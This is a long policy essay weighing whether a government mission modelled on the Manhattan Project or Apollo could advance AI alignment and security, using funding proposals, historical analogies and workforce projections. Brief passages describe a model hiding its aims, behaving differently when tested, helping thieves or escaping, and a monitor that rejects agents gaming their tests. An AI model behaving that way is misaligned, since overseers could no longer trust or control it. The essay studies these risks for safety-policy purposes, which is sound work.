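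Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a central AGI project less dangerous if the US government starts one, without arguing for or against doing so. She recommends that the project's leaders keep measuring how hard alignment is, plan for what happens after AGI, and stay willing to abandon the race if they can't finish it safely.

She proposes seven safeguards, the most important of which are for stopping development. Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff and leaders could each order an emergency pause. Before moving to the next stage, the team would have to make a positive case that doing so was safe.

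A board of technical experts would have to approve major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more freedom. Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. An internal audit team would check the project's risk management, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

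For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The other safeguards are a group to track rival countries and prepare for negotiations, research on ways to verify international agreements, and limits on using AI to automate the project's research. She gives no budget. Most of these measures would cost little compared with training frontier models, but the delays they caused could be a serious disadvantage in a race.

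Hastings-Woodhouse reads the Defense Production Act more broadly than Belfield does. She writes that, read literally, the act means the president could compel companies to accept contracts and could control the supply of computing power, which might in effect ban frontier training outside the project. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A program that depended on compulsion would be legally safer with a new law.

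### "Pacing the Frontier" and computing quotas

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They want these tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

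The letter names no budget, agency or research program. "Support" could mean money, diplomacy or new laws. The tools would probably include ways for countries to check each other's data centers, which would be closer to AI security than to alignment research. This work could start without a frontier model, but testing the tools properly would require access to the computers that train such models.

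The signatures show that a government effort would have allies inside the companies. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which also quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff figures, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's.

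A week later the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options for US regulation. One would fund safety research through a quota on computing power. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. They would also have to use at least 25% for safety research or donate that share to nonprofits, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. The safety quota would start at about 5% and rise if the method worked.

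Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used the safety share to improve its products would then pay the whole cost of work that also benefited its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of the research to avoid revealing them. Auditors with access to the companies' internal records could approve exceptions to the publication requirement.

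If OpenAI and Anthropic together spend the $150 billion to $175 billion that investingLive reported for 2026, 25% of that would be $38 billion to $44 billion a year, about the same as Apollo's peak year. Even 5% would be $7.5 billion to $8.8 billion, more than ten times the known public and philanthropic total for 2025. These are rough upper estimates for the two companies, because the spending figures are unaudited and may include more than computing. The companies would bear the cost, but Congress would need to pass a strong law and someone would have to pay the auditors.

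### Proposals with a stated budget

Several recent American proposals name a sum, but none of them proposes mission-scale funding for alignment or AI security. The Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026) calls for $1.2 billion for the Genesis Mission in fiscal year 2027 and at least $3 billion a year (about 70% of DARPA's budget) from 2028. Despite the title, the money would go toward connecting supercomputers, laboratories and datasets for science. Its author is president of the University of Arizona and chairs an Energy Department subcommittee on Genesis, and universities would be among the beneficiaries.

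A House bill, H.R. 8516, would authorize $300 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for AI research at the Energy Department, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation. The $1.8 billion total would cover general AI tools, efficient hardware and access to supercomputers. The bill to make CAISI permanent is more closely related to AI safety, but its latest version includes only $100 million a year, about 2% of DARPA's budget.

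Other bills would fund safety work more directly but have no clear cost. Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* describes a grant program whose managers would give Congress a plan and budget within a year. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists a bill to create an AI evaluation program at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Trahan, includes shared testbeds, prize challenges, a national research computing resource and a report on the security of model weights.

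### One laboratory, many contracts or shared facilities

The main proposals differ most in how much power they would give the government over companies:

| Proposal | Goal | Who does the work | Money | Access to frontier models | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission | AGI before China | Companies with government support | No figure | Not specified | Act of Congress |
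| Hammond | Study and control very powerful AI | Companies, officials and outside scientists | Several billion dollars | Compulsory, in government data centers | Power to compel companies |
| Las Vegas Review-Journal | Solve alignment | Public and private researchers | No figure | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chessen and Martell | Lead in trustworthy AI and spread its use | Federal program with companies, states and civil society | About $100 billion a year for seven aims | By agreement with companies | Mostly power to spend |
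| Belfield | Build advanced AI with allies | Companies and allied governments | Hundreds of billions of dollars in total | Shared by the partners | International agreements and contracts |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Make a central AGI project safer | The project's own staff | No figure | The project builds the models | Board with authority from Congress |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Be able to slow AI down | An international effort | No figure | Not specified | Not specified |
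| AI Futures Project | Slow AI down and expand safety research | Companies or nonprofits | 5% to 25% of companies' computing power | Companies' own models, with outside auditors | Federal mandate |

A government could put AI safety research in one central laboratory, fund a portfolio of contracts, or build facilities that many researchers share. A central laboratory would give its scientists full access to frontier models and keep the models under one security system. It would also cost the most, since the government would have to match AI companies' spending or take over their work. If the laboratory's leaders chose the wrong approach to alignment, few outsiders might have enough access to notice.

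Contracts are better suited to alignment research, because different teams can try different approaches and a funder can start small, without any new power over companies. But a university with a grant and no access to a frontier model can't test its method on frontier models, where it matters most that the method works. AI security needs contracts too, mostly to improve protection at data centers that companies already own.

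A shared facility could solve the access problem without a government laboratory that builds its own frontier models. Companies would place their models in a secure data center, and researchers from many institutions would study them there. Hammond's plan includes such a facility, and a government could adopt that part without also training the most powerful models in the world, as he proposes. The most promising design for alignment is probably a portfolio of contracts combined with a shared facility.

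Congress would still have to decide whether companies must take part. Companies can provide substantial help voluntarily. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, they have promised Genesis $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. But Genesis uses AI to advance science, which gives the companies good publicity. A safety program would look for faults in their products, and a company could withdraw its model just when researchers found a reason to delay its release.

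## Whether AI safety is the kind of problem a mission can solve

Congress has heard calls for a new Manhattan Project before, mostly for energy. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service asked how closely energy research resembled the Manhattan and Apollo programs. Besides funding, it compared how threatened people felt, how clear the goal was and who would use the technology. Economists and climate researchers who studied the same analogy add that the science must be mature enough to support engineering and that the government must control the people who do the work.

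### Why energy research was different

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both responses to a dangerous rival. Energy research had no such rival, although President Carter called his 1977 energy campaign the "moral equivalent of war". The Congressional Research Service judged the threat from expensive oil to be mainly economic and expected the threat from climate change to be gradual.

The goals of energy research were also less clear. Anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or a crew had come home from the Moon. Energy research had to diversify supplies, produce technology that would sell, and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Making fuel from coal reduces oil imports but is bad for the climate. The government itself used the bomb and the Moon rockets, but it needed private companies and households to buy new energy technology.

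In January 2009 a House bill listed seven measurable goals for a "New Manhattan Project", to fix the problem of unclear goals. In June the House voted 256 to 172 against substituting it for a larger climate bill. One goal was a solar plant that could generate 300 megawatts at no more than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which an inspector could check with a meter and accounts. Another was a way to capture and store a coal plant's carbon dioxide with an estimated chance of escape of at most 1% over 5,000 years. Nobody can observe that, so the program would have had to rely on a calculation. AI safety also has some goals that can be checked by measurement and others that can only be estimated.

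The synthetic fuels program of the 1980s showed how much the customer matters. *A “Manhattan Project” for climate change?* (Yang and Oppenheimer, 2007) recalls that when Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, Senator J. Bennett Johnston predicted that historians would rank its achievements with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Then oil prices fell, private demand for synthetic fuel vanished, and the program ended in 1986. South Africa did build a synthetic fuel industry, but its government bought most of the fuel and ordered oil companies to close some of their refining capacity.

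### The Moon and the ghetto

Shortly before Apollo 11 launched in 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy and a group of poor Black families told NASA that the money would be better spent on feeding people. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, replied that poverty made Apollo "look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*. The economist Richard Nelson asked in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto* why a country that could reach the Moon made so little progress on the problems of its poorest neighborhoods.

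In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) accepts that some problems get too little money, but he thinks the bigger difference is how easily people can experiment. Aircraft designers could test a new wing in a wind tunnel, get a quick and reliable answer, and expect the wing to behave much the same way in flight. Each result also taught them some general science, which suggested better designs.

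In teaching, by contrast, methods that succeed in an experimental school often fail elsewhere, partly because nobody can say exactly what made them work. The lasting effects also take years to appear. Nelson quotes a finding from education research that students may learn an idea for a test and go back to their old beliefs outside the classroom, a problem alignment researchers will recognize.

He concludes that it is "a poor bet" to spend heavily on improving practice where understanding is weak. The funder should pay for the underlying science first, and accept that this may take a long time. Practice does sometimes improve without that understanding. Sailors learned to prevent scurvy with limes long before anyone knew about vitamins, because a lime is the same treatment every time and everyone could see who stayed healthy.

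Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz turned this thinking into three rules for when research can fix a social problem, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* (2008) summarizes:

1. The technology itself must contain most of what solves the problem, as a vaccine does, instead of depending on how skillfully people apply it.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by criteria that few of them dispute.
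3. The research should improve a standard technology that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson accept research on problems that don't fit these rules, but they want governments to describe it honestly, as basic research that may fail and will take a long time to produce benefits.

### The argument over climate technology

*The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) added global warming to the hard cases. By then several politicians and scientists had called for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program for the climate, and critics had answered them.

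Yang and Oppenheimer thought the Manhattan Project's budget might suit the climate problem but its methods did not. The government had covered its contractors' costs and paid them a fee, so they couldn't lose money. It had also kept the work secret, concentrated authority and guaranteed a buyer. Of these, a peacetime program could copy only the generous subsidy.

Yang and Oppenheimer separate two reasons why markets produce too little clean technology. Companies underinvest in research because competitors can copy the results. They also have little reason to use clean technology while pollution costs them nothing. Research money helps with only the first problem. For the second, Yang and Oppenheimer wanted a tax, a cap on emissions or a performance standard, which sets what a product must achieve but leaves the method open. That would create demand, which would in turn encourage research.

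In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin emphasized that people in every country would have to replace equipment they already owned, in industries from electricity to dairy farming. Early versions of the new technology would cost more and break down more often, and the technology would then need decades of improvement. A single breakthrough would not be enough. They recommended long-term support for many approaches, with several funders competing.

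One part of this argument is weaker for AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas millions of people decide how to heat a house or run a farm. A safety method that these companies adopted would reach most of the systems that matter. The argument about incentives still applies almost unchanged, because a company that pays for safety bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit.

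### Mazzucato's defense of missions

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known defender of missions for problems on Earth. In the Noema interview *The Mission-Oriented Government*, she argues that governments should start from a problem such as climate change and work backward to what public and private organizations can each contribute. She sees a mission as a concrete way to tackle a broad challenge. Her five criteria, as listed by Aalborg University, include a measurable goal with a time limit and encouragement for bottom-up solutions. So she isn't asking every program to copy the secrecy and central planning of the Manhattan Project.

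A Social Europe article defending missions grants that today's missions tackle more "wicked" problems than the Moon landing did. Wicked problems are ones that people can't agree on how to define and can never finish solving. The article points out that the landing also needed many industries, from aerospace to textiles.

Critics don't think this is enough. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that Mazzucato cites Nelson's book but doesn't explain in detail how a mission would overcome the differences he described. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023) draws on case studies of past missions, and its first conclusion is that missions can't solve wicked problems.

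Mazzucato's own criteria settle part of this dispute. If a mission needs a measurable goal and a deadline, then "make AI safe" isn't one, any more than "end poverty" is. A government would have to choose something narrower. Two examples, one from each branch of AI safety, show how much depends on the choice:

- *AI security*: build a data center from which a well-funded state can't steal a frontier model.
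- *Alignment research*: develop a reliable test for whether a model has aims it is hiding.

| Condition | Manhattan | Apollo | Energy research | Secure data center | Test for hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Yes | Yes | Weak | Mostly | Disputed |
| Recognizable goal | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly | Not yet |
| Mature science | Partly | Yes | Varied | Mostly | No |
| Government customer | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Barely |
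| Control over the work | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Little |

The entries for the two AI goals are judgments, and the reasons for them follow.

### A shared threat

People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy can agree that a rival state shouldn't steal American models. If one did, those who want to beat China would lose their lead, and those who want to slow AI down would see a dangerous model pass to someone they can't regulate. The main exception is companies that publish their model weights, since anyone can already download them.

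There is less agreement that alignment should be the priority. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter showed that many AI company employees are worried about losing control of AI. But experts also warn about biological weapons, cyberattacks, market manipulation and false information, and someone who worries mainly about one of these may not put hidden aims in AI systems first. Energy research had the same difficulty, because several threats led to several goals.

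Public support can also come from a single event. Boston Review's *Back Down to Earth* credits the pandemic with creating the resolve behind Operation Warp Speed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning about AI, but its visible harm was far smaller than that of COVID-19.

### A goal people can recognize

"A well-funded state can't steal the model" is still too vague for a contract. To make it precise, the government would have to state the attackers' budget, how long they have, what they know about the building and whether they can bribe an employee. It would also have to define theft, perhaps as leaving with enough of the weights to run the model. Then it could hire a team to attempt the theft under those conditions.

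Engineers can divide a goal like protecting a model's weights from theft into parts and calculate how much each part contributes. If the weights fill one terabyte and the data center lets out no more than 10 gigabytes per day, copying the whole model over the network would take 100 days, which gives the guards time to notice. A thief could shorten that by compressing the file or carrying a disk out of the building, so the design also needs rules for compression, searches and storage. A limit this tight would be more suitable for a data center used to develop models than for one that serves millions of customers.

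The goal for alignment is harder to write down. Researchers don't agree on what it means for a model to have an aim, so they can't yet say exactly what the test should detect. A DARPA-style contest could plant secret goals in models for the test to find, but even a perfect score would prove less than it seems to. If a test catches every one of a set of planted models, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

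> highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of planted models tested

After 60 successes in a row, the test might still miss 5% of such models. Lowering that possible miss rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that even a 0.1% risk of failure could be too high if the failure would be catastrophic. These estimates also assume that the planted models are a fair sample of the ones the test will face later, which they may not be.

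Security has part of this problem too. Navaie describes alignment as a matter of proving that something bad won't happen, and a data center's owner has to show that too. But security failures are easier to learn from. If the hired attackers succeed, they have the file, everyone knows it, and the engineers can trace how they got it. When a test misses a model's hidden aims, the model passes and nobody notices. Security therefore gets the sharp feedback that Nelson thinks progress needs, and alignment mostly doesn't.

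A model can also change its behavior because someone is testing it, which a wall or a lock can't do. This is another reason the data center is closer to an ordinary engineering specification than alignment is. But the two aren't completely separate, because a capable model with aims of its own might help a thief from inside the building or try to escape on its own.

### Science mature enough to engineer from

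Encryption, access controls, guarded buildings and background checks all exist. A data center that could keep out a well-funded state would need better versions of them, and probably some new hardware, but it would build on the kind of standard technology that Sarewitz and Nelson look for. It fits their first rule less well because security also depends on people, and a tired or bribed employee can defeat a good design.

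Companies already use standard methods to train models to behave acceptably, which gives alignment researchers a starting point. But researchers have no reliable way to tell whether these methods have changed a model's aims or only its behavior. Doctors dealing with scurvy could do without a theory as long as they could see who was sick, while a model with hidden aims looks the same as a safe one.

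Some evidence also suggests that alignment researchers seldom check each other's work as a mature science requires. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. Four of the ten reported how their methods performed in the worst case or under attack. This was a pilot in which one person coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose results might determine whether a dangerous system is released.

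### A government customer

Governments would buy secure data centers for their own use, for example to run models on classified information. They could then require similar security from companies that want government contracts. But companies own most of the data centers that hold frontier models, and upgrading those would depend on the companies' own spending, a subsidy or regulation.

A performance standard like the one Yang and Oppenheimer proposed for pollution would work fairly well for data center security. The government could require a data center to withstand a defined attack and let the owner decide how. It can't write a similar standard for hidden aims in AI models until someone has invented a test for them. Regulation may be the best way to create demand for alignment research, but it depends on measurements that the research hasn't yet produced.

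Having a government customer doesn't guarantee good research either. After an official report in 1971 called for research to follow demand, Britain moved a substantial part of the Medical Research Council's money to the health department, which was supposed to commission the research it needed. Mowery and colleagues report that the department lacked the expertise to do this, and that the government ended the arrangement for medical research in 1981. A defense or commerce department ordering alignment research could easily have the same problem, since few officials know the field.

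### Control, and the trouble with nuclear analogies

No official has the kind of power over frontier AI that Groves had over the Manhattan Project or NASA had over Apollo. Groves could drop a method of enriching uranium, and NASA could order its contractors to change a design. UnHerd points out that NASA's human spaceflight office also controlled its budget, its supplier contracts and its hiring.

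In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She writes that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of alternatives, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution, and now appears throughout government rhetoric. In February 2025, for instance, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

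Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and the heads of a few companies decide when to release AI models. Gibbons finds this analogy useful as a warning about leaving so much to single individuals. But a nuclear strike does its damage at once, while a released model does harm later, through what many users choose to do with it. She also quotes two other experts who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a powerful, general tool to the public. She thinks the government needs time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

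Her argument is stronger against a Manhattan Project for alignment than against one for security. Guarding model weights is much like guarding plutonium, although a thief can copy weights without removing them. A government can also control its own buildings and set conditions for its contractors. But alignment research has to influence what private companies train and when they release it, and a central laboratory would have no power over either.

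Less control over researchers could be an advantage, since they can pursue ideas that a director would reject. An alignment program most needs control over access to models and over what happens after a bad result.

### What scientists knew in 1942 and 1961

The best reply to these arguments is that the earlier missions also began with unsolved science. Nobody had achieved a controlled chain reaction when the Army took on the bomb project, and the United States had only just put a person into space when Kennedy proposed landing on the Moon. On this view, requiring mature science first would have ruled out both programs.

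The NASA working group that reported in February 1961 thought Apollo could land people on the Moon without a breakthrough. Engineers had to build a much larger rocket and learn to join two spacecraft in orbit, but they understood the physics and could calculate how much thrust and fuel they needed.

The Manhattan Project shows that a mission can start before its science is settled. In early 1942 physicists had known about fission for only about three years, and they didn't know which way of making fissile material would work. But they could measure how readily uranium atoms split and estimate from that how much material a bomb would take. Their measurements also exposed mistakes, such as the plan to use the gun design for plutonium. Alignment researchers can't yet measure the main thing they want to control, so their field is further back than nuclear physics was in 1942.

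Governments can still start now. The United States paid for two years of fission research before it approved the factories, and Nelson advises funding understanding first. But a large alignment program would be paying for basic science, so nobody could honestly promise a result by a certain date.

A second reply is that a program can back many approaches at once without knowing in advance which will succeed. The Manhattan Project did this. *A New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy Independence*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Don Gillespie, an engineer at Los Alamos, who remembered it as "trying all possible approaches simultaneously, without regard to cost". But all those approaches had to produce the same thing, so Groves could compare two uranium plants by how much enriched uranium they produced and drop the slower one. Approaches to alignment have no common product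 to compare.

A portfolio can also work without one fixed goal, as it did in British medical research. In 2006 government and charities were spending about £2 billion a year on this research, through several funders that sometimes competed and never fully merged. Mowery and colleagues think it succeeded partly because of this diversity, and partly because drug companies spent heavily on research and were eager to use the results. British agricultural research had fewer funders and weaker demand from industry, and it achieved much less.

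The portfolio argument is a good reason to spend public money on alignment, possibly a great deal of it. But a portfolio with many funders and no single goal or deadline is close to what Mowery and colleagues recommended in place of a Manhattan Project. The secure data center could be a mission in the older sense, with one manager, a specification and a deadline. Alignment research could use the same model for a few narrow tasks, such as finding planted goals, while most of the money went to researchers who are still working out what to measure.

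## How fast the alignment workforce could grow

About 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, including alignment research, model testing and some AI security. A government could offer these people more money immediately, but to get much more research done it would need to recruit people from other work or automate part of the research. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both hired enormous numbers of people within a few years. Most of them weren't researchers, so the research groups inside each program are a better guide to how fast alignment research could grow than total employment is.

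### The Manhattan Project's workforce

Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after Groves took charge. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes the figure from a once-secret personnel report. Construction employment peaked early in 1944, and after that most workers ran the plants. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, less than 2% of the peak workforce, although it received 4% of the money. Other scientists worked at universities such as Chicago and Columbia, so researchers made up a somewhat larger share of the workforce than the Los Alamos staff alone.

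Many more people passed through the Manhattan Project than worked there at any one time. Contractors had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, which he rounds to half a million, or one American in 250. He assumes that the project replaced roughly 17% of its workers every month, a rate that fits the hiring total. The number of individuals may be lower, because the project could have hired some people twice.

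The turnover was mostly in construction. It averaged 20% a month among builders at Hanford and 17% among those at Oak Ridge, but only 6.6% among the people who operated the Oak Ridge plants. A construction site can keep working with that much turnover, but a research group that replaced a sixth of its members every month would lose most of what it had learned.

### NASA and its contractors

Better records exist for Apollo. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, count the agency's own employees every six months and sort them by occupation:

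| Date | NASA employees | Scientists and engineers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1958 | 7,966 | 2,648 | 33% |
| June 1959 | 9,235 | 3,194 | 35% |
| June 1960 | 10,232 | 3,509 | 34% |
| June 1961 | 17,471 | 5,765 | 33% |
| June 1962 | 23,686 | 8,161 | 34% |
| June 1963 | 29,934 | 10,978 | 37% |
| June 1964 | 32,499 | 12,427 | 38% |
| June 1965 | 34,049 | 13,265 | 39% |
| June 1966 | 35,708 | 14,060 | 39% |
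| June 1967 | 35,860 | 14,455 | 40% |
| June 1968 | 34,641 | 14,221 | 41% |

In June 1962, 27% of NASA's employees were tradespeople and laborers, 24% did administrative or clerical work, and 14% were technicians and other technical support staff. Many of the scientists and engineers spent their time supervising contractors instead of doing research. NASA kept its people much longer than the Manhattan Project did. In 1962, NASA lost about 2,800 permanent employees, or roughly 1% a month.

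Contractors employed far more people than NASA did. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that their workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Adding NASA's own staff gives about 411,000, the source of the popular figure of 400,000. But Van Nimmen and colleagues write that Apollo was never more than 60% of NASA's effort. If the 411,000 covers all of NASA's work, Apollo employed at most about 250,000 people at the peak.

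Levine (1982), in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, reports that NASA relied on contractors because it couldn't have hired civil servants fast enough and because it wanted later cuts to fall on contractors' staff instead of its own. Contracts also let it get around the White House budget office's limits on staff numbers. But contract workers often sat beside civil servants and did similar jobs, and in 1967 a Civil Service Commission judge ruled that most of the support contracts were illegal.

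### Where the researchers came from

Both programs grew quickly because they could recruit people who already had most of the skills they needed. The Manhattan Project brought in physicists and chemists from universities and other war research. The war made recruiting easier, but the draft threatened to take people away, and even at Los Alamos young scientists needed deferments.

NASA started with about 8,000 employees of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aircraft research agency. In July 1960 the Army transferred 4,256 people to NASA, including von Braun's rocket team. That transfer accounted for nearly three-quarters of NASA's growth in the second half of the year. NASA also borrowed military officers who had managed missile programs, usually for three-year tours. It had 77 of these officers at the end of 1960 and 323 at the end of 1966.

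*Organizing for Exploration* claims that just over 80% of NASA's engineers and scientists in the 1960s and 1970s carried experience from NACA, the Army missile agency or Navy organizations. That many can't have transferred from them, because NASA grew from 5,201 scientists and engineers at the end of 1960, after the big transfers, to 14,060 in mid-1966. Most of the later arrivals must have come from elsewhere, many presumably from aircraft and missile companies. The claim is more believable if it refers to the origins of the laboratories that staff joined.

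An AI security program could recruit in the same way, because there are already many network defenders, hardware engineers and people who run secure buildings. The military and intelligence agencies could lend staff, as they did to NASA. Alignment research would have to draw mainly on machine-learning researchers. They know how to train and test models, but they would have to learn which alignment problems are still open and why the obvious solutions fail.

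Nobody has a good estimate of how many researchers would move into alignment. The Alignment Project's first call drew applications from hundreds of institutions, so interest extends well beyond the organizations that specialize in AI safety. It is also hard to say how soon newcomers become useful. One recent study of alignment methods counted people as experienced if they had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and written a relevant paper, and its participants averaged 2.5 years. That suggests a machine-learning specialist might need a year or two, while someone starting a degree would need many more.

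### The count of AI safety researchers

The figure of 620 comes from a list of organizations, with full-time staff at each estimated from its website. The list includes 68 active technical groups at companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. A separate list has about 490 people in policy, governance and advocacy, whose work matters for AI safety but is not alignment research.

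The technical count is probably too low. It leaves out many academics who study relevant problems without calling their work AI safety, and it misses most Chinese groups. It lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a staff member estimated 18. Its figures of 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI also look low. It does count one small group twice, which slightly inflates the total. The true figure could plausibly be two or three times as high.

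The growth rate is a little more reliable, as long as the list misses a similar share of people each year. A curve fitted to 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year. An earlier count found about 300 people in 2022, so the field has roughly doubled in three years, which is 26% a year. Part of that increase may come from a more thorough search.

At 21% annual growth, the field adds about 130 people a year. Training programs can supply a good part of that. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for a few months, took about 100 people in its summer 2025 round. Some participants already work in the field or return to their studies afterwards, so not all add to its size.

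### How long it would take to reach 10,000

Ten thousand researchers would be close to the number of scientists and engineers NASA employed in early 1963. With steady growth, the time needed is:

> years = ln(target ÷ present number) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

*Personnel Growth*, a table based on NASA headquarters figures, counts the scientists and engineers in the group that ran the first American crewed flights and later became the Houston center. The group had 35 in October 1958, 329 in December 1960 and 1,514 in June 1963. This may be the most useful historical case for alignment because the group was similar in size to the alignment workforce when its fastest growth began.

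Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, and the example calculation assumes that the laboratory grew from 200 people to 2,000 in two years.

| Growth rate | Per year | Years from 620 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2010–2025 | 21% | 14.6 |
| AI safety, 2022–2025 | 26% | 12.0 |
| All NASA scientists and engineers, June 1961 to June 1962 | 42% | 8.0 |
| NASA's crewed-flight group, December 1960 to June 1963 | 84% | 4.6 |
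| Los Alamos, tenfold growth in two years | 216% | 2.4 |

At its present growth rate, the alignment field would reach 10,000 people around 2040. If it already had 1,500 people in 2025, reaching 10,000 would take ten years. The Los Alamos figure also depends on the starting point. If the laboratory had begun with 400 people, matching its growth rate would bring alignment to 10,000 people in 3.5 years.

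The alignment workforce probably cannot grow as fast as Los Alamos did. The laboratory had to hire about 1,800 people, including support staff, and could recruit scientists from a whole country at war. Alignment would need more than 9,000 researchers and would have to compete for them with companies that want them to build more capable models.

Supervision also limits how fast the field can grow. Suppose one alignment researcher in four can train two newcomers a year, and nobody leaves. The field would then grow by 50% a year and reach 10,000 researchers in about seven years. A government could speed this up by paying experienced researchers to teach, but they would do less research in the meantime.

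### What more money does to pay

Public research funding can raise salaries instead of producing more research. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, and new scientists take years to train, so part of a sudden increase in funding goes to paying the same people more. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves might be 30% to 50% too high. Higher pay also raises costs for companies that receive no public money, which may then cut back their own research.

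Suppose a government doubles a field's budget and average pay rises by 20%. If salaries are the only cost, the number of researchers rises by 67% instead of 100%.

The effect on alignment could be smaller than in physics, because the field can draw on a much larger pool of machine-learning researchers. But few people can lead an alignment team, and a large program would bid up their pay first. The program might then mostly move them from companies and nonprofits to public projects, without adding much research.

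The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) doubled between 1998 and 2003. In 2009, Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen reported that this rapid increase and the slowdown that followed had caused serious problems in the job market for biomedical researchers. The extra money also hadn't fixed the poor career prospects that put many young people off science. Freeman and Van Reenen recommended giving a larger share of grants to younger researchers, who have more years left to use what they learn.

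Doubling in five years means growing by about 15% a year, which is slower than AI safety is already growing. The NIH supported a far larger workforce, so the alignment workforce could grow as fast without repeating the NIH's problems. Still, a machine-learning researcher with a secure job has little reason to switch to alignment for a grant that ends in two years.

Government pay is a more immediate obstacle. The standard US federal pay scale was capped at about $195,000 a year in 2025, while leading AI companies advertise research jobs at $300,000 or more, not counting shares. NASA had a similar problem. Levine describes the agency struggling to keep its engineers and, in the early 1970s, failing to match industry's offers to the few Black scientists and engineers it wanted to recruit.

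Contracts and grants avoid much of this problem, because universities and companies set their own salaries. Ten thousand researchers at $300,000 each would cost $3 billion a year, less than DARPA's budget. Finding that many researchers would take a government much longer than funding their salaries.

### An experiment with automated researchers

AI systems that do research could change these estimates. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. In August, a broader study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, helping with harmful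 requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Chen did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, and the agents used Anthropic's models.

For each fault, the process went like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
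3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to read.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours. On each test, the score measured how much of the distance to perfect behavior the training had covered:

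> share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

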